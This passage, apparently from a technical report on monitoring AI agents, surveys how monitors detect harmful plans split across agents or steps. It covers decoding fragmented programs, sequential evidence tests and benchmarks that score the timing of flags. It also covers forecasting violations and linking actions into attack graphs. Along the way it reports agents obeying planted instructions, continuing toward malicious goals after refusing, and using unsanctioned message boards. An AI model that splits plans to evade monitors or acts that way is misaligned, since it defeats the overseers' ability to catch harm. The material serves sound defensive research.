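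The results were similar on three other models. With no monitor, between 58% and 100% of the attacks whose individual parts looked harmless succeeded, depending on the model. Single-fragment monitors and data-flow tracking left these rates unchanged, while the decoded view reduced them to zero. With only 50 attacks per model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

But Hu and Wang had given the winning monitor the family of encodings that the attack used, which a firm would not usually know for a new attack. The 50 out of 50 is therefore a ceiling. It shows what a monitor could achieve if it already had a way to recover the program, not how well one would work in practice.

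The language-model search is a more realistic test because the model had to find the program itself. Hu and Wang gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the fragments and asked it to judge whether they contained a hidden program and to propose up to five reconstructions. They scored the reconstructions automatically. The model's reconstructions from harmless traffic often looked like code too, and one scored higher than any attack. The search's AUROC was 0.521.

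The model's initial judgements were more informative than its reconstructions. It judged 76% of the attacks suspicious, compared with 34% of the harmless traces. Because R − F ≤ ε, a true gap of 42 percentage points requires a distance of at least 0.42 between the two groups in the view the model had. With 50 traces in each group, the gap is uncertain by about 18 points either way, but even the low end is well above zero. The undecoded fragments therefore contained evidence when read together, and scoring the reconstructions discarded most of it. A false-positive rate of 34% is far too high for blocking agents automatically, but it might be tolerable for choosing which traces to send to a more expensive monitor.

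The ten attacks that the neural detector blocked also seem to have contained surface traces of the attack. When Hu and Wang used a second published attack whose fragments had no such traces, the detector blocked none of 50, and the monitor given the decoded content again blocked all of them.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) helps explain why decoding makes such a difference. In standard information theory, processing a message can never add to the information it contains about something else. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead count only the information that a given class of observers can use. For a person, or a program that analyses ordinary language, decryption can raise a message's usable information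 from almost none to a great deal. In Hu and Wang's test, the full trace and the decoded program could contain the same information about the attack, but a monitor that looked for code could use only the decoded version.

### Other kinds of harm and other kinds of traffic

The main tests divided each program into three fragments, and nearly all the programs collected data and sent it to an outside address. When Hu and Wang replaced the program with a harmful instruction in ordinary language, the monitor trained on harmless traffic had an AUROC of 0.406, compared with 0.956 for the equivalent test on code. This comparison used only one example of each, but the result is unsurprising because the monitor looked for code and the instruction contained none. The monitor would have the same limitation with the theft in the three-agent firm, which involves no hidden program.

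A monitor that measured how code-like the text was also did badly when the harmless traffic included programming work, with its AUROC falling to 0.090. Real programs looked more like code than the scattered fragments did, so the monitor ranked most of the harmless cases as more suspicious than the attacks. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have had to flag 96% of the harmless traffic. The monitor given the decoded content still had an AUROC of 1.000. Reid and colleagues found that programming is the main setting in which firms design agents to work together, so the version of the test with harmless code is probably closer to real use.

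Hu and Wang also varied the number of fragments. The single-fragment monitor had an AUROC of 0.000 for two, three and five fragments, and 0.972 for ten. An AUROC of zero means that every attack scored lower than every harmless case, so attack fragments were easy to distinguish from harmless ones in those tests, but the monitor's scores were reversed. This doesn't affect the proof, though it does show that a monitor's failure in these experiments is not always an example of the limit the proof describes.

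The limit also matters less when attackers do not disguise the parts of their plan, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The tasks GTG-1002 gave its sub-agents come closer to looking harmless individually.

### A wider view and a more informative one

Adding material to a view cannot reduce what an ideal monitor could detect, because the monitor could ignore the addition. In Kontorovich's terms, this follows from the *data-processing inequality*, because a narrower view is the result of processing a wider one, and processing cannot increase the distance between harmful and harmless cases. The added material may not improve detection, though, if it contains no new evidence or a real monitor cannot use it.

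Xu's experiments separate these possibilities using an assistant that serves many customers and sometimes tells one customer another's private details. The monitor reads a request and the assistant's reply. In one condition, Xu drew the correct detail and the leaked one at random from the same small pool, so a leak looked exactly like a correct answer. All nine language models Xu tested performed at chance, the best any monitor could have done.

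When Xu placed the same detail in sessions of 2 to 64 turns, with the other turns unrelated to whether a leak had occurred, the monitors' accuracy stayed at chance at every length. They improved only when they received a different kind of evidence, a second run of the request made after Xu changed the other customers' data. If the stated detail changed too, it must have come from another customer's records. The models averaged 90.0% accuracy with both runs and an explicit instruction to compare them, 65.8% with both runs but no instruction, and 50.4% when they only imagined a second run.

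At the opposite extreme, Xu made the leaks obvious. For example, the assistant might give a blood group when the customer had asked for a delivery address. A 20-line program detected every such leak, but the nine models averaged only 60.9%. Adding one sentence asking whether the detail was of the right kind raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all well behind the best current systems, so the exact scores may be out of date. They still show that a monitor can fail to use decisive evidence that it can see.

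Xu accordingly divides a monitor's errors into three kinds. Some are irreducible for a given view because that view lacks the evidence. Others come from missing knowledge, as when a monitor has all of Hu and Wang's fragments but not the encoding. In the rest, the monitor has the evidence and enough knowledge to recognise it but fails to use it, as with the blood group. Showing the monitor more of the trace can fix only the first kind, and only if the added part contains the missing evidence.

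A wider view can make a simple monitor worse. Xu compared two monitors that looked for differences between the original run and the repeat. One compared only the detail the customer had asked for, and it caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but only 1.4% of leaks in an incidental remark elsewhere in the reply. The other flagged any difference. It caught 90.4% of leaks in incidental remarks, but it also flagged 75.7% of harmless replies, because the assistant's wording varied from run to run.

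Xu derives a condition under which a monitor that flags any difference benefits from watching an additional part of the reply. Suppose the monitor already watches the places where 90% of leaks occur, and the remaining 10% occur in one other place. Watching that place too improves balanced accuracy only if harmless variation appears there less than 10% of the time. A monitor that could tell leaks from harmless variation would not face this trade-off, which is another reason to improve the comparison before widening the view.

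The same distinction applies when the view includes an agent's written reasoning. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proves that reasoning can improve detection only if it contains information about the agent's output, but that such information does not guarantee an improvement. The information may concern an aspect of the output unrelated to harm. Even when it is relevant, a monitor may misunderstand the reasoning or misjudge whether the resulting action is harmful.

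Anwar and colleagues show that, in theory, using the agent's own model as the monitor removes the first of these errors, because that model can predict from the agent's reasoning what it will do. This could help if agents developed a private code. The monitor could still misjudge the action, however, as METR found with its reviewing agents at OpenAI.

A monitor can miss a harmful plan even when it has the complete record. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026) considers groups of agents that each make ordinary-looking requests to a service and together map its contents. The detector sees every request that reaches the service, but if the attackers' combined requests follow exactly the same pattern as harmless traffic, it can do no better than chance. The defender then has to demand new evidence, such as stronger proof of authorisation, or reveal less to everyone, or accept that some information will leak.

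The firm with three agents may be in this position until the mailing agent sends the email, even if it merges all three traces. The firm could instead require a signed request from the auditor before the access agent opens the customer folder. A thief would then have to open the folder without a signed request or forge one, and a monitor could check for either.

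## Following one interaction turn by turn

A single step often contains too little evidence to justify a flag, but a monitor that follows a whole interaction can add up weak clues as they arrive. It must collect enough clues to avoid false alarms before the step that completes the harmful plan. Statisticians have known how to combine such evidence since the 1940s, but flagging at the right time has proved harder in tests on agents.

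### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose a monitor applies a yes-or-no check to every step, and the check flags 12% of the steps in harmful traces and 8% in harmless ones. A flagged step is 0.12/0.08 = 1.5 times as likely in a harmful trace as in a harmless one, and an unflagged step is 0.88/0.92 ≈ 0.957 times as likely. If the steps are independent, the monitor can multiply these *likelihood ratios* to get the evidence from the trace so far. The product starts at 1, rises by 50% after each flagged step, and falls by about 4% after each unflagged one.

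More generally, let oₛ be what the monitor sees at step s, with probability P(oₛ) in a harmful trace and Q(oₛ) in a harmless one. The evidence after t steps is

Λₜ = [P(o₁)/Q(o₁)] × [P(o₂)/Q(o₂)] × … × [P(oₜ)/Q(oₜ)].

If the steps are not independent, each probability has to take the earlier steps into account.

The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares this evidence with two thresholds. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) explain that the monitor flags the trace if Λ reaches 1/α, clears it if Λ falls to β, and otherwise reads the next step. α is the highest acceptable probability of flagging a harmless trace, and β is the highest acceptable probability of clearing a harmful one. Wald proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer steps on average if the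 steps are independent and all follow the same distribution. Ignoring the lower threshold makes sense when monitoring agents, because an agent that has behaved well for 50 steps can still begin a harmful plan at the next one.

The upper threshold works because evidence does not grow on average in a harmless trace. In the example, the expected multiplier for the next step is

0.08 × (0.12/0.08) + 0.92 × (0.88/0.92) = 0.12 + 0.88 = 1.

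The same is true of any check, because weighting each ratio P(o)/Q(o) by Q(o) leaves P(o), and these probabilities sum to 1. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value a *martingale*.

*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, follows from this property and limits the probability of a false alarm. Suppose the monitor stops following a trace once its evidence reaches 100, and a share q of harmless traces reach that level. Those traces contribute at least 100q to the average evidence over all harmless traces. The other traces cannot offset this, because evidence is never negative. Since the average cannot exceed 1, q is at most 1/100. By the same argument, the probability that a harmless trace ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

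This limit applies to the whole trace, regardless of its length or how often the monitor checks it. False flags on single messages add up over a long trace, but a monitor that flags a trace only when the evidence reaches 100 will flag at most 1% of harmless traces. Because attacks are rare, most flagged traces may still be harmless.

The cost of the low false-alarm rate is a long wait. In a harmful trace, the logarithm of the evidence grows on average by

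0.12 ln(0.12/0.08) + 0.88 ln(0.88/0.92) ≈ 0.0095

per step. It has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes roughly 480 independent steps. Few plans last that long. The divided plans in the main test by Pramod and colleagues average about 30 messages. To reach 100 at the thirtieth step, the monitor would need at least 14 flagged steps, but it should expect only three or four.

A more informative check shortens the wait far more than any change to the arithmetic could. A check that flagged 30% of harmful steps and 2% of harmless ones would typically need about eight steps.

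### Unknown attacks and late starts

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing what harmful traces look like, and nobody knows that for a new attack. An *e-process* doesn't require this. It is any running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value on harmless traces is at most 1, whatever rule determines when the monitor stops. Ville's limit still applies, so the threshold can stay at 1/α.

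One way to build an e-process is to treat monitoring as a series of bets. Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that starts with one unit of wealth and stakes it at each step against the trace being harmless. The bets must not have a positive expected profit when the trace is harmless, so the accumulated wealth measures the evidence against the trace being harmless. A poor guess about what attacks look like slows the growth of wealth in harmful traces but does not increase the false-alarm rate.

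*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to coding agents that were likely to fail at their task. The method learns readable rules from past traces. A rule might apply when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. The monitor then bets that the rules will apply more often than they do in runs that need no intervention. With a small coding model, this reduced the text the model processed by 34%, but it stopped 13.6% of the runs that should have continued.

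The sequential test assumes that a harmful trace is harmful from its first step. If a plan begins after 20 harmless steps, the evidence from the better check will typically have fallen to about 0.004, and the monitor will need about 18 harmful steps instead of eight to raise it to 100.

The *cumulative sum* method, or CUSUM, is a classical remedy. It adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it becomes negative:

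Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[P(oₜ)/Q(oₜ)]).

Because of these resets, a long harmless opening cannot offset later evidence of a harmful plan. But each reset also gives a harmless trace another chance to reach the threshold, so a long enough one will eventually cause a false alarm. Designers therefore usually set the CUSUM threshold by the average time between false alarms.

### When the harmless rates are wrong

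All of these methods rely on knowing what harmless traces look like. Suppose the monitor assumes that the check flags 8% of harmless steps, but the true rate is 10%. The expected multiplier is then about 1.011 instead of 1. The logarithm of the evidence also rises slightly on average, so the evidence would be certain to reach 100 on a harmless trace that ran long enough.

The monitor can also raise too many false alarms when the average rate is correct. Suppose 8% of harmless traces are security audits, and the check flags every step in those audits but no steps in other harmless traces. The average is still 8%, but twelve flags in a row take the evidence to about 130, because the monitor counts one clue, the subject of the task, twelve times. It would therefore flag every audit of at least twelve steps, and its false-alarm rate could be 8% instead of 1%.

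Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, address both problems for monitors that predict whether an agent will answer correctly. Because a monitor's successive scores generally depend on one another, at each step they train a classifier on the whole sequence of scores so far and convert its output into a likelihood ratio. This ratio is only an estimate, and the 1/α threshold is guaranteed only for a true e-process, so they set the threshold from data. They record the highest ratio reached in each of a set of successful traces, then choose a threshold that few successful traces should exceed.

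This repair needs at least 299 successful traces to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of such traces will cause an alarm. Lowering the limit to 0.1%, which would be more useful when attacks are rare, requires almost 3,000.

The examples must also be truly harmless and resemble later traffic. The test in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) checks a model's responses for signs that a compromised server is leaking the model's weights. Its guarantee holds only if the examples come from a period when the server was known to be uncompromised, and the model, hardware, software and mix of prompts stay the same afterwards. The guarantee covers only changes that begin after that period. A known clean period would have been hard to find at OpenAI, whose agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A baseline collected in June could have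 included that behaviour as normal.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. When the monitors checked solutions to mathematical problems, the version with the 1/α threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rate on one of two models, while the version with a calibrated threshold stayed within its limit. The simple monitor caught about as many errors as the calibrated version, but earlier, after about half of the solution. It also raised alarms earlier in conversations where people tried to get harmful answers from a model, though the calibrated version caught more of these conversations.

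A monitor that never adds up scores across turns could compete in the conversation test because the safety model based each score on the whole exchange up to that turn. The quality of the scores mattered more than the statistical method. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset, where the scoring model was trained for the task, but fewer than 80% on the other, where they used a general safety model.

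### Crediting a flag only when it is timely

The monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested also reread the interaction as it grows. Their benchmark measures whether a monitor flags a harmful trace and whether its first flag comes at a useful point. It contains about 6,200 traces:

- 1,165 traces of tasks that a user divides into several requests, of which 582 pursue a harmful goal;
- 582 versions of the harmful tasks with unrelated harmless requests inserted between the steps;
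- 1,644 copies of harmful traces that end with the agent refusing to continue;
- 2,828 traces in which a tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent obeys in 1,881 cases and ignores in 947.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an openly available model, generated the agent's steps and the fictional tool results in the divided tasks. It also continued recorded agent runs to produce the traces with planted instructions.

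The benchmark defines a *harm window* for each harmful trace. The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. A monitor earns *window credit* only if its first flag is inside the window.

In one 72-message trace, a user has an agent steal a company's financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14. At message 25 it commits to sending the email to employees, which opens the window. It then collects the passwords that some of them send back and logs in to the company's portal. At message 67 it announces that it will send the stolen data to the attacker's email address, and it does so at message 68, which closes the window. A monitor gets no credit if it first flags the trace at message 14, before the window opens, or at message 71, after it closes. First flags at messages 25 and 67 get equal credit, although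 by message 67 the agent has already stolen passwords and entered the portal. Window credit therefore shows whether a monitor could have prevented the final harm, but doesn't measure how much harm it could have prevented.

The median window is 10 messages long for divided tasks. It is only two for planted instructions, because the agent usually announces the harmful action and then immediately carries it out.

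### Good detection, poor timing

Pramod and colleagues compared monitors that differed in what they read and what they judged. These are the results with Gemma as the monitoring model and a limit of 10% on false positives:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUROC, divided tasks | Recall, divided tasks | Window credit, divided tasks | AUROC, planted instructions | Window credit, planted instructions |
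|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.921 | 0.624 |
| Whole history | The intent of the tasks | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.166 | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Whole history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.433 | 0.985 | 0.949 |
| Quotations extracted from the history | The agent's behaviour | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.495 | 0.990 | 0.900 |

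On divided tasks, reading the history helped every monitor tell harmful traces from harmless ones. Yet the monitor with the highest AUROC had the lowest window credit. It flagged almost 96% of harmful traces, but its first flag was inside the window in only 17% of them. The monitor with the most accurate timing used two model calls, one to select suspicious passages from the history and another to score those passages without seeing the rest. Even this monitor missed the window in half of the harmful traces. At the threshold that gave it the most window credit, it flagged most of these traces too early and never flagged most of the others.

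The intent monitor does poorly partly because it scores every message, including the user's. It often flags the request just before the agent's first harmful commitment, but the window opens only with the agent's reply, so the flag is one message too early. When Pramod and colleagues counted only the scores on the agent's messages, the intent monitor's credit rose from 0.166 to 0.410, almost level with the action monitor's 0.433.

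The credit figures in the table are also optimistic, because Pramod and colleagues chose each monitor's threshold to maximize its window credit on the same traces they used to score it. A stricter threshold can increase window credit, because a monitor that no longer flags the preparatory steps may place its first flag inside the window. A firm would need labelled attacks to tune its threshold this way.

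When the researchers instead set thresholds from a separate tenth of the harmless traces and averaged the results over 500 random splits, recall barely changed, but credit fell to 0.359 for the monitor that extracted quotations and 0.035 for the one that judged intent. The monitor that read only the current message scored 0.327, while the one that read the history and judged the action scored 0.260. Reading the history therefore reliably helps monitors detect divided tasks, but does not reliably help them time the first flag.

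The intent monitor failed on planted instructions because the harmless traces in that test also contain a malicious instruction, which the agent ignores. The same instruction therefore appears in both the harmful and harmless traces for a monitor that judges the content of the conversation. The intent monitor gave its maximum score to 63% of the harmless traces, so no threshold could keep its false positives below 10%.

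Inserting harmless requests into the divided tasks lowered recall by only 0.01 to 0.05 and changed window credit by no more than 0.05 in either direction. Harmless steps lower the running total in a sequential test, but a language model that rereads the history can still connect the harmful ones. When the researchers asked Gemma to reword traces that a monitor had caught, at most 5 of 40 escaped detection. The harmful actions stayed fixed in this test, so it provides little evidence about an attacker who can change what the agent does.

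When a monitor rereads the whole interaction at each new message, the total text it reads grows with the square of the number of messages, if they are of similar length. Using more computation for each judgement did not reliably help. Asking Qwen3.6 27B, another open model, to reason step by step made it produce 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly lowered its AUROC on divided tasks. The same change slightly improved Gemma's performance.

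The monitoring model's size mattered more for planted instructions. Within one model family, window credit for judging the agent's action rose from 0.26 with 2 billion parameters to 0.94 with 27 billion.

### The case for and against early flags

Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what triggered it. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were for preparation that the labelling rules exclude from the window by design, such as drafting a deceptive message, looking for a target's login details, or compiling a profile of a private person. Two were for actions that already met the definition of harm, so the label was a few steps late. Only one was for a step with nothing harmful before it.

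A monitor that stops the agent at the draft protects the victims from the whole attack, including the password theft, which a flag at message 67 would have come too late to stop. The monitors were also selective, since their thresholds limited false positives to about 10% of harmless traces.

But that limit may not hold for legitimate work that involves the same preparation as a harmful plan. For example, a company that tests its staff with imitation phishing emails would have an agent write much the same draft as an attacker's agent. The harmless traces in the benchmark are ordinary multi-step tasks. Some begin with the same research request as a harmful trace, but the benchmark has no matched set in which an agent does all the same preparation for a good reason.

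How much an early flag disrupts legitimate work also depends on the response to it. Blocking an agent at the draft ends the task. Sending the trace to a reviewer, or asking the user to confirm the purpose, delays legitimate work by a few minutes. Window credit is the same for all these responses.

The start of the window is uncertain as well. Another model, Claude Opus 5, decided where each harmful trace in the divided tasks first became harmful, without seeing the attacker's stated goal. When GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 40 of the same traces under the same rules, it chose the same message in 27 of them (67.5%). Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all. No human labelled any of the traces. Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful traces, and the researchers left these out of the timing results.

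Some tolerance therefore makes sense. When Pramod and colleagues opened the window four messages sooner, credit for the five monitors they compared rose by between 0.14 and 0.27. The monitor that extracted quotations reached 0.633, and the one that judged the current action reached 0.577. The ranking did not change, so it does not depend on exactly where the window starts. However, a grace period cannot settle whether preparation should count as harm. A 16-message grace period also gave every monitor at least 0.70, and at that length the scores were of little use for judging timing.

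### Agents that refuse

An agent may recognise a harmful plan and refuse to go on. To test how monitors respond, Pramod and colleagues copied harmful traces up to a chosen point and ended them with a refusal. In the strictest version, the agent refuses instead of making its first harmful commitment. It has then done nothing harmful, so the benchmark counts any flag as a false positive.

With most monitoring models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these traces, at thresholds meant to flag at most 10% of harmless ones. In almost all of the flagged traces, the preparation triggered the flag before the agent refused.

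The intent monitor did worse. With Gemma, it flagged 95% of the traces and gave the refusal an average score of 9.3 out of 10. It was rating how malicious the tasks were as a whole, and an agent's refusal because the requests look like fraud is strong evidence that the tasks are malicious.

One could reasonably object to counting these flags as errors, because the user did make a series of requests that served a harmful goal and might try again in another session. A firm that wants to find malicious users would regard the flags as correct, but for a firm that wants to stop harmful actions, they use up reviewers' time on cases the agent has already handled.

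But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reports that several models explicitly refused a malicious request and later took steps towards carrying it out, often beginning with something minor such as inspecting files. The agent's software recorded the refusal as text but did not end the task, so the agent kept planning. The copied traces in the benchmark end at the refusal, so they cannot show how often a flag at that point would have prevented a later action. After a refusal, a monitor could lower the suspicion level but keep checking the agent's actions, or the software could end the task.

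### Forecasting a later violation

Some monitors flag early on purpose because they try to predict harm before it begins. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) built one for agents doing ordinary work with no attacker, where the agent may still, for example, email confidential data.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert these into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. An agent reaches the highest level when it has accessed sensitive data, used the network, and done something irreversible.

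The forecast comes from a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these probabilities from 285 traces. An agent at the mild level, for instance, had a 13% chance of moving straight to a violation at the next step. If **P** is the table of all such probabilities, then multiplying it by itself h times gives the chance of a violation within h steps:

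Pr(violation within h steps from level i) = [**P**ʰ]ᵢ,ᵥ,

where v stands for the violated level. From the mild level, the chance within five steps was 46%. It varied greatly by type of task, from 85% for research and communication to less than 5% for system administration and debugging. The monitor therefore uses a separate table for each type, and flags a trace when the forecast exceeds a threshold.

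On 72 test traces, 38 with violations and 34 harmless, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the harmless traces. It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the harmless traces. Showing it the three most recent actions raised these figures to 57.9% and 47.1%. Because the test set had only 34 harmless traces, the monitor's true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%.

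The type of task may explain nearly all of this success. In the full set of 357 traces, every communication task ended in a violation, as did 80% of data-handling tasks, but only 3 to 4% of the others did. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, regardless of the actions taken, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flagged 20 of the 171 harmless traces (12%). The monitor's results on the test set are almost the same, so they provide little evidence that the sequence of actions improved the forecast.

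The definition of a violation is also crude. The rules check whether an agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether it removed the data first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may have inflated the violation count in communication tasks. They also report that every agent left running indefinitely would eventually commit a violation, but real agents stop when they finish their tasks, and the result follows largely from a model in which exposure to data and tools can only increase.

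These rules would rate the copying of customer records in the three-agent firm's merged trace as a mild risk and the email to an outside address as a violation, whether the recipient was a thief or the auditor.

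## Recognising that one step prepares another

Dhodapkar and Pishori's risk levels record how exposed an agent has become, but not which earlier step exposed it. A monitor can also track that step if it has a list of what each action needs and what it makes possible. In 2000, Templeton and Levitt proposed describing computer attacks this way, which they called the *requires/provides model*. Each step of an attack requires certain capabilities, such as a working login, and provides others. Different steps can provide the same capability, so a defender who tracks capabilities does not have to list every possible sequence of steps in advance.

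### Matching effects to later needs

Intrusion detectors produce a stream of separate alerts, many of them false. Ning, Cui and Reeves applied the requires/provides idea to these alerts in 2002, and Cui developed tools for the analysis in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation Based on Prerequisites and Consequences* (2002). An alert's *prerequisite* is what must be true for the reported attack to succeed, and its *consequence* is what may be true if it succeeds. When the consequence of one alert meets the prerequisite of a later one, the analyst links the two.

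The same procedure works for agents' actions:

1. List what each type of action requires and provides.
2. When an agent acts, record the effects, the time, and the particular file, folder or account involved.
3. When a later action requires one of those effects, draw a link to it from the action that provided the effect.
4. Work out what has become possible. Start with the facts that now hold, add the effects of every action whose requirements they meet, and repeat until nothing new appears. If the result includes a harmful state, the agents could bring that state about.

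Cui conjectured that linked alerts are more likely to be true than isolated ones. This is plausible, because false alerts would usually link up only by chance. In the experiments, considering only linked alerts significantly reduced the rate of false alerts.

Links between agents' actions are weaker evidence of harm than links between the alerts in Cui's graphs, because a detector had already found each alert suspicious. An agent's harmless work also consists of steps that prepare one another. For example, a reporting agent needs the results of earlier steps to produce its reports.

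### The three-agent firm as a graph

The list for the theft of customer data is short:

| Action | Requires | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| Access agent opens the folder | Authority over the folder's permissions | Read access for the reporting agent |
| Reporting agent copies the records | Read access to the folder | A portable file in the shared workspace |
| Mailing agent sends the file | The file, and a channel to outside addresses | A copy of the records outside the firm |

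The access agent has its authority from the start, and the mailing agent has its outside channel. The graph then grows as follows:

| Latest step | Links in the graph | Further steps needed for a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| Opening | None | 2 |
| Copying | Opening → copying | 1 |
| Sending | Opening → copying → sending | 0 |

Checking only whether a leak is possible is little use here, because the firm's permissions allow one before any agent has acted. Counting the steps left before a leak is more useful, because a monitor could examine outside emails more closely once a leak is one step away. The firm could also require a person to approve any change to the folder's permissions. The calculation would then treat a leak as possible only after someone had approved opening the folder.

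An audit produces the same links and countdown, because the graph does not show whether the recipient is entitled to the records. To distinguish the two cases, the firm could record the auditor's signed request as a fact and define the harmful state as customer records held by someone without a signed request. The audit then ends without reaching the harmful state, although once the file exists, a leak is still one step away.

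### Steps missing from the log

Suppose the monitor has no log from the reporting agent. It sees the access agent open the folder and the mailing agent send an attachment, but no recorded action produced that attachment. This unmet requirement suggests that a record is missing, and the list of actions suggests that the missing step needed read access and produced a file. Intrusion analysts reason the same way to propose attacks that their detectors missed, then look for confirmation in the raw system logs.

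If the access agent's log is missing instead, the remaining logs show the copying but no step that granted the read access it required. But the reporting agent may have had that access for years, so the monitor can infer a missing step only if it has a record of who had access at the start.

The mailing agent's log is the most dangerous one to lose, because no recorded action depends on the email. Without that log, the graph ends with a file in the workspace, just as it would if no email had been sent. A monitor can infer a missing preparatory step from the later step that needed it, but it cannot infer in this way a missing step that completes the plan.

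Unmet requirements can also reveal preparation done in another run, such as the inherited accounts in the AISI test. A monitor that checked whether every account had been issued to the agent or created in the same run could have detected the inherited accounts from the later run's trace alone.

### Inferring a goal from part of a plan

A graph of what is possible does not show which outcome an agent is working towards. *Plan recognition* means inferring an agent's goals and plans from some of its actions. Most early methods compared those actions with a library of known plans. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a planner, a program that searches for an optimal sequence of actions that achieves a goal (the shortest one, if all actions are weighted equally). The planner needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes, much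 like the information in the requires/provides model. A goal explains the observed actions if at least one of its optimal plans contains them in the order they were observed.

This rule can exclude the true goal as soon as an agent takes an unnecessary step. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, which Ramírez and Geffner published in 2010, therefore gives each goal a probability. For a goal G and observed actions O, the planner runs twice. One run finds c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions. The other finds c(G, not O), the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. The probability of the observations is

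P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β[c(G, O) − c(G, not O)])),

where β is a positive number that controls how strongly the agent prefers cheap plans.

In the three-agent firm, let O be opening the folder and copying the records. A leak is impossible without both actions, so the cost of avoiding them is infinite and P(O | leak) = 1. If the goal is instead an internal sales summary, an agent could produce it in one step from existing totals or in three steps through the customer records. The cost difference is 2, so with β = 1, P(O | summary) = 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. The two actions are therefore about 8.4 times as likely if the goal is a leak as they are if the goal is a summary. An audit also requires both actions, so P(O | audit) = 1 and observing them cannot distinguish an audit from a leak.

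Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six kinds of problem, including intrusion detection with an average of 15 possible goals. Given 10% of the actions, or about two out of 18, the planner always ranked the true goal as most likely, alone or tied with others. On average 1.8 goals shared the top rank, and this fell to 1.13 with 30% of the actions.

These results are weaker evidence of early warning, because the observed actions were sampled from the plan and could include late steps. The simulated intruders also followed the most efficient plan, and the method gave every goal the same prior probability.

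### When the harmful goal is rare

A firm should not give theft and ordinary work equal starting probabilities. Suppose that one in 1,000 sequences of this kind is a theft, which gives odds of 1 to 999. Suppose also that opening the folder is 4 times as likely in a theft as in harmless work, copying the records is 5 times as likely, and sending the file to a new outside address is 20 times as likely. By *Bayes' rule*, the monitor multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

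| Latest step | Odds of theft | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| Opening | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
| Copying | 20 to 999 | 2.0% |
| Sending | 400 to 999 | 28.6% |

Most of the evidence arrives with the step that completes the plan. The monitor can still use that evidence in time if the software scores the email when the mailing agent requests it, before sending it.

Whether the firm should intervene at a 2% probability of theft depends on the cost of a leak, L, and the cost of an unnecessary intervention, c. An intervention that would prevent the leak is worthwhile when the probability of theft exceeds c/(c + L). Suppose a leak would cost $100,000 and wrongly blocking the auditor's report would cost $5,000. The threshold for blocking is then 4.8%, so the firm should block the email but not the copying. If calling the auditor costs $500, the threshold for calling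 is 0.5%, so the firm should call after the copying.

If every agent that gains access to the folder, harmless or not, then copies the records, the copying adds no evidence. Its ratio is then 1 instead of 5, and the final probability is only 7.4%.

Steps can be stronger evidence of a harmful plan when they are linked. Suppose that on 20% of harmless days, agents open a folder, copy records and email a file outside, but the file contains records from the newly opened folder on only 1% of harmless days. Suppose also that a theft always includes all three steps and links them. The three steps are then 5 times as likely on a day with a theft as on a harmless day, while the linked chain is 100 times as likely. If one day in 1,000 includes a theft, a monitor would estimate the probability of a theft that day at 0.5% from the steps alone and 9.1% from the linked chain.

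### Whose plan is it?

Extending plan recognition to several agents makes it harder to say who is pursuing the goal. In *An AI Planning-Based Approach to the Multi-Agent Plan Recognition Problem*, Shvo, Sohrabi and McIlraith give the example of Ann, Bob and Carol cooking dinner. Bob cuts vegetables for his salad, and Ann uses some of them in her pasta sauce. If an observer asks about Bob alone, their method includes the sauce among his possible goals because he contributed to it.

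By the same rule, the leak would be a possible goal of the access agent, even though the agent believed it was serving a legitimate request. This fairly describes the agent's contribution but not its intent. An investigator would still have to find out who made the request.

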